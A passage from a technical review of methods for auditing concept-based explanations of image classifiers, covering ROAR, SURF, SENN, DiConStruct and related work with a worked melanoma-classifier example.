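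CaCE is an average, so opposite effects can cancel. If ink raises the score by 0.6 on light skin and lowers it by 0.6 on dark skin, and the images are evenly split, ink's CaCE is zero. Testing an additive explanation of a single photograph requires the effect in that photograph, which can be measured by starting from the real image and changing the concept. Removing the glasses from one portrait lowered a classifier's probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. The classifier had learned from pictures in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses.

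*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, compares explanations with individual effects measured on pairs of texts. It reports the distance between the explained and measured effects, and how often the explanation orders two concept changes correctly. If the true effects were 1.35 for the veil and 0.60 for the ink, an explanation that credited them with 0.135 and 0.06 would get the order right but make both effects ten times too small. An additive explanation needs to do well on both measures, since its terms are supposed to add up to the score.

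### Deletion and retraining

Deletion is an easier test to run. The auditor ranks the pixels of an image by importance, replaces the top fraction with a neutral value such as the average colour, and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. A steeper fall counts as evidence that the ranking is better. To test concepts instead of pixels, auditors grey out image patches, set concept scores to zero, or switch off parts of the network, as Chen and colleagues did with filters.

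One objection is that the network has never seen pictures full of grey holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of intact photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mostly because the pictures were unfamiliar to it.

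Their alternative is remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important 10% with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set and measure their accuracy on the matching test set. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each.
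4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall for a random ranking.

The first test used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, and a ranking that was exactly backwards. Plain deletion made this ranking look good because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. On photographs, three basic heatmap methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine 15 noisy heatmaps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

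Retraining fixes the validity problem, but it tests a new network rather than the one the explanation described. Suppose the old network relies only on ink, while the veil is the more reliable sign of melanoma. If a wrong explanation credits the veil, ROAR removes the veil, the new network must rely on ink, and accuracy falls. If a correct explanation credits ink, ROAR removes ink, the new network relies on the veil, and accuracy falls little. The wrong explanation would therefore score better on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the original network used the removed inputs. That is plausible if the original network used the best evidence available, but a network that relies on a shortcut may not.

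ROAR also gives some rankings better scores for reasons unrelated to any network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps after computing them. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. The shape of the removed area seems to cause this. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when half the pixels were removed at random and 28.2% when a random rectangle of the same size was removed.

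Deleting a concept requires deciding what counts as its absence. Kumar and Ahuja point out that setting a concept to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts. They also cite work in which researchers concealed their models' reliance on an undesirable feature by making the models behave differently on unnatural inputs. A developer who knows that an auditor will grey out patches could do the same.

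### SURF and the random-concept check

Kumar and Ahuja presented a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It tests, without altering inputs, whether the concepts and importances shown to a reader add up to the network's outputs. They designed it for methods that automatically discover concepts as directions in a network's last layer.

Such tests need a surrogate that turns the explanation back into an output, and a flexible surrogate can compensate for errors in the explanation. Let a be the strength of the veil and b the strength of the ink, and suppose a network's score is 2a. An explanation uses two concepts that each mix veil and ink, a + b and a − b, and reports importances of 1.5 and 0.5. Weighting the concepts by these importances gives 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = 2a + b, which is wrong whenever there is ink. A surrogate that fits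 its own weights will arrive at 1 and 1 and output exactly 2a. The explanation then looks perfect, but the reader is never shown the weights that produced the match.

Two earlier measures have this fault in different ways. The measure introduced with ICE, a method for discovering concepts, rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's own last layer, but never uses the reported importances. The measure introduced with ConceptSHAP, another discovery method, trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations.

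SURF trains nothing. For each class, it multiplies every concept's strength in the image by its reported importance and adds up the results:

surrogate score = importance₁ × strength₁ + … + importanceₖ × strengthₖ

This has the same form as the network's last layer, so a perfect explanation is possible. For example, if a class has last-layer weights (3, 4) and an image has activations (2, 1), the network's score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, apart from a constant. The weight vector has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Using that direction as the concept gives a strength of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and multiplying this by an importance of 5 gives the same score of 10.

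SURF compares the network's outputs with the surrogate's over all classes, using two measures. The first is the average absolute error in the class scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities computed from those scores, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network's probabilities for three classes are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the surrogate's are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the top class matches but the second measure is 0.40. Kumar and Ahuja use both because large score errors in unlikely classes barely affect the probabilities, while an average over many class scores can hide an error in the predicted class.

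To compare the measures, they started with an exact explanation of a 50-layer classifier with 101 kinds of object. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should report more error at each step. These were the probability errors:

| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
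| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF behaved as it should. When the importances were random, its surrogate still chose the network's class 97.5% of the time, which shows why matching the top class is a weak criterion.

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven published methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept with several directions instead of one.

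| Method | Top class matched | Probability error | Average error in class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT scored about as badly as random concepts. The sparse autoencoder did best, but its probability error was 0.567 on an older 11-layer network. In a test on faces, its average error against the network's own age estimates was 3.67 years, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. As the number of concepts grew, MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off, while CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse.

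Kumar and Ahuja suggest two reasons. Most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, but then have to use those concepts to score images of every other class. Some also need an uninterpretable remainder to reproduce the output, and SURF leaves that remainder out.

The results are slightly unfair to some methods. ICE's importances are TCAV scores, which measure how often a concept raises the network's output and were never meant as weights. A bad result for ICE therefore means that readers can't add up the displayed numbers to get the output, though the concepts may still affect it.

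A good SURF result doesn't show that an explanation credits the right concepts either. SURF never changes a concept, so validity isn't a concern, but it also doesn't test agreement. The surrogate that credited ink with 1.8 in a network that ignores ink also used a simple sum, and it accounted for 81% of the variance in the clinic's photographs. SURF applies only to a network's last layer.

For an additive explainer, the random-concept check is probably the most useful part of the audit. The auditor replaces the concept scores with readings along random directions, refits the explainer the same way and compares the errors over all classes. The check matters most when a second network chooses new weights for each image.

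### Concepts that are sufficient or necessary together

Changing one concept at a time can miss a concept the network uses. Suppose a network adds 1 to its melanoma score if it detects a veil, ink or both. On a mole with both, removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so an auditor might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the score by 1.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. In the example, if the extra point decides the diagnosis, the veil and the ink are each an abductive explanation, and the two together are a contrastive one.

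Checking every combination of 200 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. They can then check a set of concepts by running the final part of the network once. The assumption can fail for a concept that counts against the prediction. For example, streaks and ink alone might be enough for a prediction of "melanoma", but not once a typical pigment network is restored.

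The bigger difficulty is erasing a concept cleanly. Canizales and colleagues compare three ways to do this inside the network. Ortho sets the reading along the erased concept's direction to zero while holding the other readings fixed. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions and drops the unwanted ones. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

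When concepts are correlated, LEACE can make a wrong explanation look right. Suppose a layer holds the veil's strength a and the ink's strength b, with a correlation of 0.9, and the network outputs 2a. To remove every linear trace of ink, LEACE must also remove the part of a that goes along with b, which leaves a − 0.9b. The output changes by 1.8b, although the network ignores ink. The mistaken explanation, which gives ink a weight of 1.8, predicts the same change. Agreement between an explanation and an intervention is therefore weak evidence when both contain the same correlation.

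Canizales and colleagues dropped SPLiCE for a 19-layer network because rewriting the activations often changed the prediction before SPLiCE had erased anything.

The searches often found hundreds or thousands of explanations per image, but in each of the four groups of images that Canizales and colleagues examined most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image for at least one erasure method. Some common explanations were odd. When CLIP was the classifier, "fairy" and "coal" were each an explanation for labelling satellite pictures as annual crops, and one explanation for "ship" combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. The classifier may have used shortcuts, or the concept directions may not match their names, since the directions came from CLIP's vectors for words rather than from labelled images. The 19-layer network had the least plausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues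 say the cause may be errors in translating between its activations and CLIP's.

### Checking what a concept score responds to

All these tests assume that the concept score measures the right thing. *ConceptSMILE* checks this by dividing an image into about seven regions, blacking out 50 combinations of them and recording how each concept score changes. It then fits a model that predicts these changes from which regions were hidden, giving more weight to images that still resemble the original.

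The study used 40 images of the retina to compare a segmentation model, which outlines structures, with a model that answers questions about images. For blood vessels, hiding more of the relevant area was associated with larger changes in the question-answering model's score, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across four collections. The correlations for lesions were weaker, at 0.18 to 0.45. Adding a date to the picture hardly changed the segmentation model's explanation for the optic disc, but adding a hospital logo changed its explanation for blood vessels a good deal.

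These figures describe the concept scores, not how they affect any diagnosis. Black regions also violate the validity condition unless the model was trained on images containing them, so a large change may be partly due to the blackness itself.

### The order of the tests

The cheap tests should come first because they can make the others unnecessary.

1. Compare the explainer with one fitted to random concepts, over all classes. If the random version fits about as well, the explainer is too flexible for its fit to count as evidence. If the named concepts do better but still leave large errors, the list probably lacks something the network uses, or the importances can't be added up.
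2. Change one concept in some pictures and look only at the concept scores. If the veil score moves when someone draws ink, the veil detector is partly an ink detector, and any credit given to the veil is hard to interpret.
3. Test the alteration itself. An edit that leaves every concept in place should leave the score alone, and changing something the network must use should move it. If either check fails, the method of alteration is at fault, and its results count neither for nor against the explanation.
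4. Change one concept at a time in the input and compare the predicted and observed changes image by image.
5. Change concepts that often occur together, first separately and then as a set. If the separate changes match the predictions but the joint change doesn't, the concepts interact, and a sum with one fixed term for each can't describe them.

The fourth test separates a faulty explanation from a faulty network. For ink with a tolerance of 0.1, the main outcomes are:

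| Predicted fall in score | Observed fall in score | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The attribution is right, and the network responds to ink |
| 0.6 | 0 | The attribution is spurious |
| 0 | 0.6 | The explanation misses a real response, perhaps by crediting the veil instead |
| 0.6 in every image | 1.2 in half the images, 0 in the rest | The average is right, but the network uses ink only in some images |

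When the second column is zero, the auditor needs to make one more check before calling the attribution spurious. If the mole also has a veil, the network may be using the veil in place of the missing ink. The fifth test would show whether it is.

Editing the network's internal state is a reasonable fallback when nobody can change the concept in the input, but the edit must not change correlated concepts. ROAR doesn't belong in this sequence because it can show whether a dataset still contains enough evidence for the task after some is removed, but not whether a particular network responds to ink.

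## Training an explainer for a fixed network

When an explanation credits ink that the network ignores, refitting the explainer to the same photographs won't help. The explainer needs other information about how the network uses each concept.

Chen and colleagues built such information into the training of their additive explainer. They described the method in 2018 and published revised results in 2019 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. They wanted to correct bias-interpreting, the tendency to credit only a handful of concepts. This fault overlaps with spurious credit but is not the same, since an explainer that spreads its credit over 200 concepts avoids bias-interpreting but can still credit a spurious concept such as ink.

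### Copying the score and guiding the weights

The explainer's main task is distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs, and its distillation loss is the squared remainder. Because many sets of per-image weights can make this loss equally small, Chen and colleagues compute a rough estimate of each weight, called a prior weight, and penalise the explainer for departing from these estimates:

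total loss = distillation loss + (β/√t) · prior loss

Here β is a constant and t counts the epochs, or passes through the training images. With β = 10, the prior loss is multiplied by 10 in the first epoch, by 2 in the 25th and by 1 in the 100th. The prior therefore matters most at the start, and the fit matters more later in training.

The prior loss has two forms. If every concept should count in favour of the class, as a dog's head does for "dog", the method rescales the explainer's weights and the prior weights so that each set sums to 1, then takes the cross-entropy between them, a standard measure of mismatch between proportions. The weight network's last step, log(1 + eˣ), keeps its outputs positive. If concepts may count for or against the class, the method rescales each set of weights to a length of 1 and takes the squared distance between them. Both forms compare only the proportions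 among the weights, and the distillation loss determines the overall size of the explainer's weights.

### Prior weights from gradients

The prior weights come from the network's gradients, the slopes of its score with respect to each activation in a layer. Chen and colleagues give two ways to compute the weights.

One way to compute concept scores and prior weights suits networks whose filters already represent concepts. Each filter scans the image and produces a map with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. The concept score is the sum of the activations in that map, and the prior weight is the average slope of the network's score with respect to those activations.

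The other way suits concept detectors that share a layer with the network. Imagine nudging the layer's activations a tiny step in the direction that raises one concept score fastest. The prior weight is the resulting change in the network's score divided by the change in the concept score:

prior weight = (∇score · ∇c) / |∇c|²

where ∇ stands for the gradient in the shared layer, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.

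The accuracy of this second estimate depends on the detector. Suppose the layer represents the veil's strength as a and the ink's strength as b, and the network's score is 2a, so its gradient is (2, 0). An ink detector that outputs only b has the gradient (0, 1), and ink correctly gets a prior weight of 0. But a detector trained on the clinic's photographs might output 0.6a + 0.8b, because ink and veil occur together in those photographs. Ink's prior weight is then 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 2 for the veil.

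With that prior, the squared-distance loss is 0.29 for the correct weights of 2 and 0, but only 0.11 for the mistaken weights of 0.86 and 1.02 from the earlier calculation with a noisy veil detector. The prior loss would therefore pull the explainer towards the wrong answer, a weakness TCAV shares.

A slope can mislead even when the detector is exact. Suppose a network's score rises from 0 to 1 as the veil's strength rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. On a mole with a veil of 0.9, the slope is zero, so the veil gets no prior weight, although removing it would lower the score by 1.

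Chen and colleagues let the prior fade because they accept that the prior weights rest on strong assumptions. Early guidance can still decide between two explanations that fit equally well. But if crediting ink makes the remainder smaller, as it does with a noisy veil detector, later training can push the explainer to credit ink again as the prior fades.

### Crediting the parts of animals

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues explained classifiers for six animals, built with four network designs. They trained the classifiers with an existing method that makes each filter in the last convolutional layer respond to one part of the animal. These filters, 256 in AlexNet and 512 in each of the other designs, served as the concepts. They looked at what each filter responded to, named the part, and added up the contributions of each part's filters.

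To measure bias-interpreting, they took each concept's share s of the total absolute contribution and computed the entropy of the shares:

entropy = −(s₁·ln s₁ + … + sₙ·ln sₙ)

If k concepts share the credit equally, the entropy is ln k, so a higher entropy means the credit is spread more widely. The table compares explainers trained for fit alone with explainers trained with the prior loss as well. The last row reports the second experiment, on faces.

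| Network | Entropy, fit only | Entropy, with prior | Network's accuracy | Explainer's accuracy, fit only | Explainer's accuracy, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.84 | 5.14 | 93.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| VGG-M | 5.02 | 5.81 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| VGG-S | 4.08 | 5.83 | 95.5% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| VGG-16 | 4.39 | 5.93 | 95.4% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Face attributes | 3.14 | 3.20 | 90.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

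Assuming natural logarithms, the prior spread the credit in AlexNet's explanations from the equivalent of 47 equally important filters to 170, and in VGG-16's from 81 to 377, with little or no drop in accuracy.

Whether credit should be spread depends on the network. If veil and ink are equally strong on a mole but the network uses only the veil, the correct explanation gives the veil all the credit. Its entropy is then 0, the worst possible score on this measure, while an equal split, which is wrong, gets the maximum of 0.69. Chen and colleagues themselves call entropy an indirect measure with no direct link to the true contributions.

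The accuracy figures compare the explainer's predictions with the true labels, but a surrogate should reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes. On dogs, the VGG-16 explainer with the prior was right 97.0% of the time and the network 94.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 2.5% of the pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation filters out irregular features and so produces a better classifier. That may be true, but correcting the network's mistakes makes the explainer a less faithful copy. Chen and colleagues also chose the explainer's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy, which slightly inflates the figure.

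Better evidence comes from the filter-removal test on dogs described earlier. Chen and colleagues rescaled the drops in score to add up to the network's score, then treated them as the true contributions. The errors below are percentages of the average score.

| Part | Fit only | With prior, β = 10 | With prior, β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 39.9% | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| Mouth and nose | 26.7% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
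| Ear | 4.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Torso | 2.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Leg | 8.4% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Mean | 16.4% | 10.0% | 8.9% |

The prior roughly halved the mean error, and almost all of the gain came from the eyes, mouth and nose. With β = 10, the errors for torsos and legs rose slightly. These results support the method because the test compares the explanation with the effect of removing filters from the network. However, the test covers only dogs, and removing every filter for a part may put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

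The test also omits an obvious baseline, which is to multiply each prior weight by its concept score. For a small change, the fall in score from weakening a filter is close to its activation times its slope, and the prior weight estimates that slope, so this baseline might match the filter-removal figures quite well without any explainer. Chen and colleagues compare their method only with an explainer trained for fit, so the results don't show how much the 152-layer weight network adds.

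### Explaining one face attribute by others

The second experiment is closer to the problem of veil and ink, because its concepts are named properties that often occur together in the data. Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. They then explained each of its scores for "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young" in terms of the other 39 attributes. They computed the prior weights from a shared layer of 4,096 activations and used the squared-distance loss with β = 0.2.

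The prior made very little difference. Entropy rose from 3.14 to 3.20, equivalent to going from 23 equally important attributes to 25. The explainer's accuracy was 85.9%, about four percentage points below the network's. For "attractive" the gap was 6.6 points, which suggests that the network's prediction of attractiveness depends on things the other attributes don't cover.

For the 2019 version, Chen and colleagues raised β for faces to 3,000, so the prior's multiplier was still 300 in the 100th epoch. The explainer's accuracy rose to 87.4%. They also replaced entropy with a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the true contributions once the explanation is known. On faces, this uncertainty was 1.65 for the explainer trained for fit and 0.48 for the one with the prior.

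That improvement is weak evidence that the explanations became more accurate. The true contributions were unknown, so Chen and colleagues approximated them by multiplying the concept scores by the prior weights, and they had trained one of the two explainers to agree with those same weights. The result confirms that the prior loss moved the explainer towards the prior, but not that the prior was right. The fit to the network's scores got worse on average, as one would expect when training pulls the explainer more strongly towards the prior.

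The removal test was not repeated on faces, so the evidence is weakest for correlated attributes measured by separate detectors, where spurious credit is most likely.

### A prior based on labels

*Explainable Person Re-Identification with Attribute-guided Metric Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to networks that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Such a network outputs a distance between the photographs, and the explainer splits that distance into one part per attribute, such as a hat or a coat. The researchers found gradients hard to use for pairs of images, so they took their prior from attribute labels.

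Under this rule, attributes present in only one of the two photographs should explain a larger share of the distance than their share of all attributes. If M_E of the M attributes differ, together they should explain at least (M_E/M)^υ of the distance, where υ is between 0 and 1. For example, if 5 of 20 attributes differ and υ = 0.5, those 5 should explain at least half of the distance. Further limits apply to each attribute separately.

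This prevents one large item of clothing from receiving all the credit, and the result probably looks sensible to users. But the rule depends only on the labels. If the network distinguishes two people by the pavement behind them, the explainer still learns to assign half of the distance to hats and bags. Chen and colleagues had avoided training on human labels for this reason.

### How the weights can hide the answer

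No prior of this kind fully removes the problems that a flexible weight network creates. Chen and colleagues admit that their explainer is itself a black box but argue that the final sum keeps the explanation transparent. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to surrogates that compensate for a poor explanation also applies here.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector picks the pixels that supposedly matter, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. Allowed a single pixel per image, L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's value can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input features fully determine the class, and there are at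 least as many features as classes, the best solution under such training selects at most one feature per input.

An additive explainer can encode the score directly in its weights, without a trained predictor to decode a message of this kind.

An explainer's weights can also depend on a shortcut that the explanation gives no credit. Suppose a network outputs 2a for unmarked moles and 3a for marked ones, where a is again the strength of the veil. An explainer can give the veil a weight of 2 or 3, depending on whether it detects ink, and give ink a weight of 0. The remainder is zero for every photograph. For a marked mole with a veil of 0.9, the explanation gives ink no credit, even though removing the ink would lower the score from 2.7 to 1.8.

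Jethani and colleagues prove a similar result, that methods like L2X leave out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a heart scan best predicts survival when troponin is abnormal, and a chest x-ray does when it is normal, the explanation will name the scan or the x-ray but never the blood test.

They solve this by training the predictor on randomly chosen sets of inputs, so that it can't learn a code from the selector. They also point out that remove-and-retrain doesn't solve the problem, because the newly trained networks can learn the code too. For an additive explainer, the earlier safeguard of fixing the predicted change before altering the image would expose the shortcut.

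### Tying the weights to the gradient

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) address this problem during training. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) also sums concept scores using weights that change from image to image, but the sum is the model's actual output. They warn that without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any deep network.

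The constraint is a penalty on weights that don't behave like slopes. With a single concept, the output is w·c, and both w and c depend on the input. When the input changes slightly, the output changes for two reasons: the concept score changes, and the weight changes. The explanation accounts only for the first. SENN penalises the second:

penalty = |∇f − (w₁·∇c₁ + … + wₖ·∇cₖ)|

where f is the output and the gradients are taken with respect to the input. The penalty is zero when the concept scores, multiplied by their current weights, account for every small change in the output.

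This detects the hidden shortcut. Suppose the score is (2 + b)·a, where a is the strength of the veil and b is the strength of the ink, and the explanation gives the veil a weight of 2 + b and the ink a weight of 0. If the inputs are a and b, a small increase in ink raises the score at a rate of a, while the explanation implies a rate of 0. For a mole with a veil of 0.9, the penalty is therefore 0.9.

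However, no explanation of that score can satisfy both demands. The true slopes are 2 + b for the veil and a for the ink, and using them as weights gives a sum that is too high by a·b. SENN can avoid this conflict by training the model itself to be almost linear around each image. An explainer for a fixed network can't change the network, so an auditor who used SENN's penalty would have to accept a larger remainder wherever concepts interact.

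On simple tasks the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report 99.11% accuracy on handwritten digits without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting. On small tabular datasets, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy. They also tested faithfulness by setting one weight at a time to zero and comparing the fall in the predicted probability with the concept's weight. Because the output is a sum, removing a term must lower the score by exactly that term, so this test mostly checks the arithmetic.

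Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. They then altered a picture of a 9 so that its concept scores resembled those of a 2, while the model still answered 9 and the weights hardly changed. Across the test images, such alterations often brought a digit's concept scores closer to those of a different digit than to those of any unaltered example of its own class. The penalty had stabilised the weights, as intended, but it does not limit how quickly the concept scores can change. A contribution is a weight times a concept score, so contributions can be unstable even when the weights are steady.

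The approach also scales poorly. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) compared SENN with a design that has no weight network and needs about 60% as much memory and training time. SENN was less accurate on everyday objects (84.5% against 91.7% on the small CIFAR-10 images and 58.6% against 65.1% on ImageNet). Sinha and Zhang blame SENN's losses in accuracy on the gradient penalty, but this comparison can't confirm that because the designs differ in several ways. In the other design, a separate classifier makes predictions without using the concepts, and training encourages the concepts to agree with its predictions. This brings back the gap between explanation and model that SENN was meant to close.

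### When learned concepts pick up the background

SENN can also learn its own concepts instead of starting from a list. Another network is trained to reconstruct the image from the concept scores, so the scores must retain information about the image. Users interpret each concept by looking at the images that activate it most. This procedure doesn't prevent a concept from representing the background.

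Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, encountered this with dashboard photographs labelled with four possible actions: drive forward, stop, turn right or turn left. The original SENN was too demanding to run on these images. A lighter version ran, but its concepts were hard to interpret. C-SENN adds two losses to it:

- A contrastive loss draws together the concept scores of photographs with the same correct action and separates the rest.
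- A second loss compares each photograph with a copy in which noise replaces everything outside the detected objects. Each concept should score similarly on both versions, and different concepts should be uncorrelated.

A concept that depends on the sky or road surface scores poorly on the second loss, because the masked copy lacks both. With 21 learned concepts, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed actions and false alarms, rose from 0.539 to 0.618. A concept bottleneck model trained on human labels scored 0.610.

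The evidence about the concepts is weaker and consists mostly of heatmaps. Some concepts highlighted traffic lights and signs, while others highlighted the right side or bottom of every object. The concepts correlated little with the 21 human labels available for the same photographs. Sawada and Nakamura see this as a chance to discover new concepts, but a concept that nobody can name is of little use to an auditor. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (a 2025 application of SENN) avoids this problem by using the input measurements directly, on the grounds that learned concept explanations are often dubious. This approach doesn't work for images because, unlike those measurements, pixels don't have meaningful names.

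The contrastive loss may also weaken the explanation, because it trains concept scores to reflect the correct action. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that if the units in a weighted sum already contain the label, the prediction comes from the network that produced them, and the weights explain very little.

C-SENN's masking is reasonable for a new model that should ignore the background, but it would be a mistake in an explainer for an existing network. If that network responds to ink beside the mole, concepts trained to ignore everything outside the mole would hide the fault.

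### Adding a causal graph

Another way to constrain an explainer is to specify how the concepts influence each other. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a surrogate around a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow might run from the veil to the ink, because surgeons mark suspicious moles, and another from the veil to the network's score. An expert supplies the graph, or an algorithm infers it from patterns of correlation.

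The surrogate first computes one hidden variable per concept from the input. These variables represent whatever the graph leaves unexplained. The surrogate then works through the graph, computing each concept from its hidden variable and its causes, and finally estimates the network's score. Training combines three losses, which push the hidden variables to be independent of one another, the concepts to match their labels, and the estimated score to match the network's. To get a concept's contribution, the surrogate sets that concept to a typical "present" or "absent" value and recomputes the score.

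This produces a causal effect within the surrogate, which may differ from the effect in the network. In the earlier example with a noisy veil detector, ink still helps predict the network's score once the detector's reading is known. An algorithm that looks for such dependence would draw an arrow from ink to the score, and the surrogate would show an effect of ink that the network doesn't have. An expert could delete the arrow, but only if they already knew that ink doesn't affect the network's score, which is what the audit is supposed to find out.

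Moreira and colleagues tested the method on the detection of warblers in bird photographs and of fraud in online purchases. Fidelity is 100% minus the average error in the predicted probability:

| Surrogate | Fidelity, birds | Fidelity, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck trained as a surrogate | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DiConStruct, same weights for all inputs | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Unrestricted network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |
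| DiConStruct, weights chosen for each input | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The surrogate in the last row outperforms even a network that is free to use the input in any way. Moreira and colleagues explain that the function that chooses its weights receives the original network's score as an input. The surrogate is partly copying that score, so its high fidelity is almost no evidence about the concepts. The version with fixed weights is a fairer test, and it does about as well as an ordinary concept bottleneck. Even its 94.3% fidelity is less impressive than it seems, because only 12.6% of the birds are warblers. A surrogate that always answered zero would have a fidelity of roughly 87%, provided the network's average probability matches that share.

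The concept predictions were right about 75% of the time on birds, so much of the detector noise that moves credit to the wrong concept remains. Moreira and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes a complete list of concepts. They measured fidelity and concept accuracy but did not change a concept in the input to see whether the original network responded as the surrogate predicted.

### Training on measured effects

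These results suggest starting with one weight per concept for all images. Weights that vary between images are worth adding only if they improve predictions for altered images, since they may fit the original images better just because the weight network is recomputing the fixed network's score. Recomputing it is harder if the weight network doesn't receive that score or the fixed network's internal activations, but ink can still influence the veil's weight if ink is on the concept list. The prior weights should also be tested as a separate explanation and compared with the learned ones.

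A stronger remedy is to replace the gradient prior with measured effects. If the auditor has photographs of some moles before and after marking, the training loss can include the squared difference between the change the explainer predicts and the actual change in the network's output. Unlike a gradient, this measurement covers the whole change from unmarked to marked skin. This loss term should keep its full weight throughout training.

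In the example with the noisy veil detector, ordinary least squares gave the veil a weight of 0.86 and ink a weight of 1.02. The network ignores ink, so raising b by 1 has no measured effect, and the added loss is a multiple of ink's squared weight. With a multiplier of 1, the weights become 1.41 for the veil and 0.27 for ink. With a multiplier of 10, they become 1.58 and 0.03.

The veil's weight is still below its true value of 2, because its detector is as noisy as before and the photographs showed only the effect of ink. Pairs of images that differ in the veil would correct this weight too, but they are much harder to obtain. The explained variance falls from 89% to 80%, so choosing the explainer with the better fit would again select the one that credits ink.

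## Training concept predictors that carry less confounding

Training an explainer on measured effects doesn't improve the concept scores. A bad score in a surrogate harms only the explanation, but in a concept bottleneck model it also affects the decisions, which the model computes from the scores.

A concept score can respond to something other than its concept. A predictor for "green back" may respond to green light reflected off water, and a predictor for tail colour may rely on the bird's head. A score for "fur" may rise slightly whenever the picture shows a cat, because the increase helps the rest of the model distinguish cats from dogs.

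### Two-stage debiasing

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove the influence of context. They start from a causal graph of how a labelled photograph comes about. For birds, the species determines concepts such as wing colour, and these determine much of what the photograph looks like. A hidden factor, such as the lighting, affects both the photograph and the concept labels that annotators give it. Another arrow runs straight from species to photograph, to allow for features missing from the concept list. The label for a concept is then

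observed label = part due to the species + part due to the hidden factor + noise

Bahadori and Heckerman assume that the hidden factor is independent of the species. If so, averaging the labels over many photographs of one species cancels the noise and reduces the hidden factor's contribution to a constant that is the same for every species.

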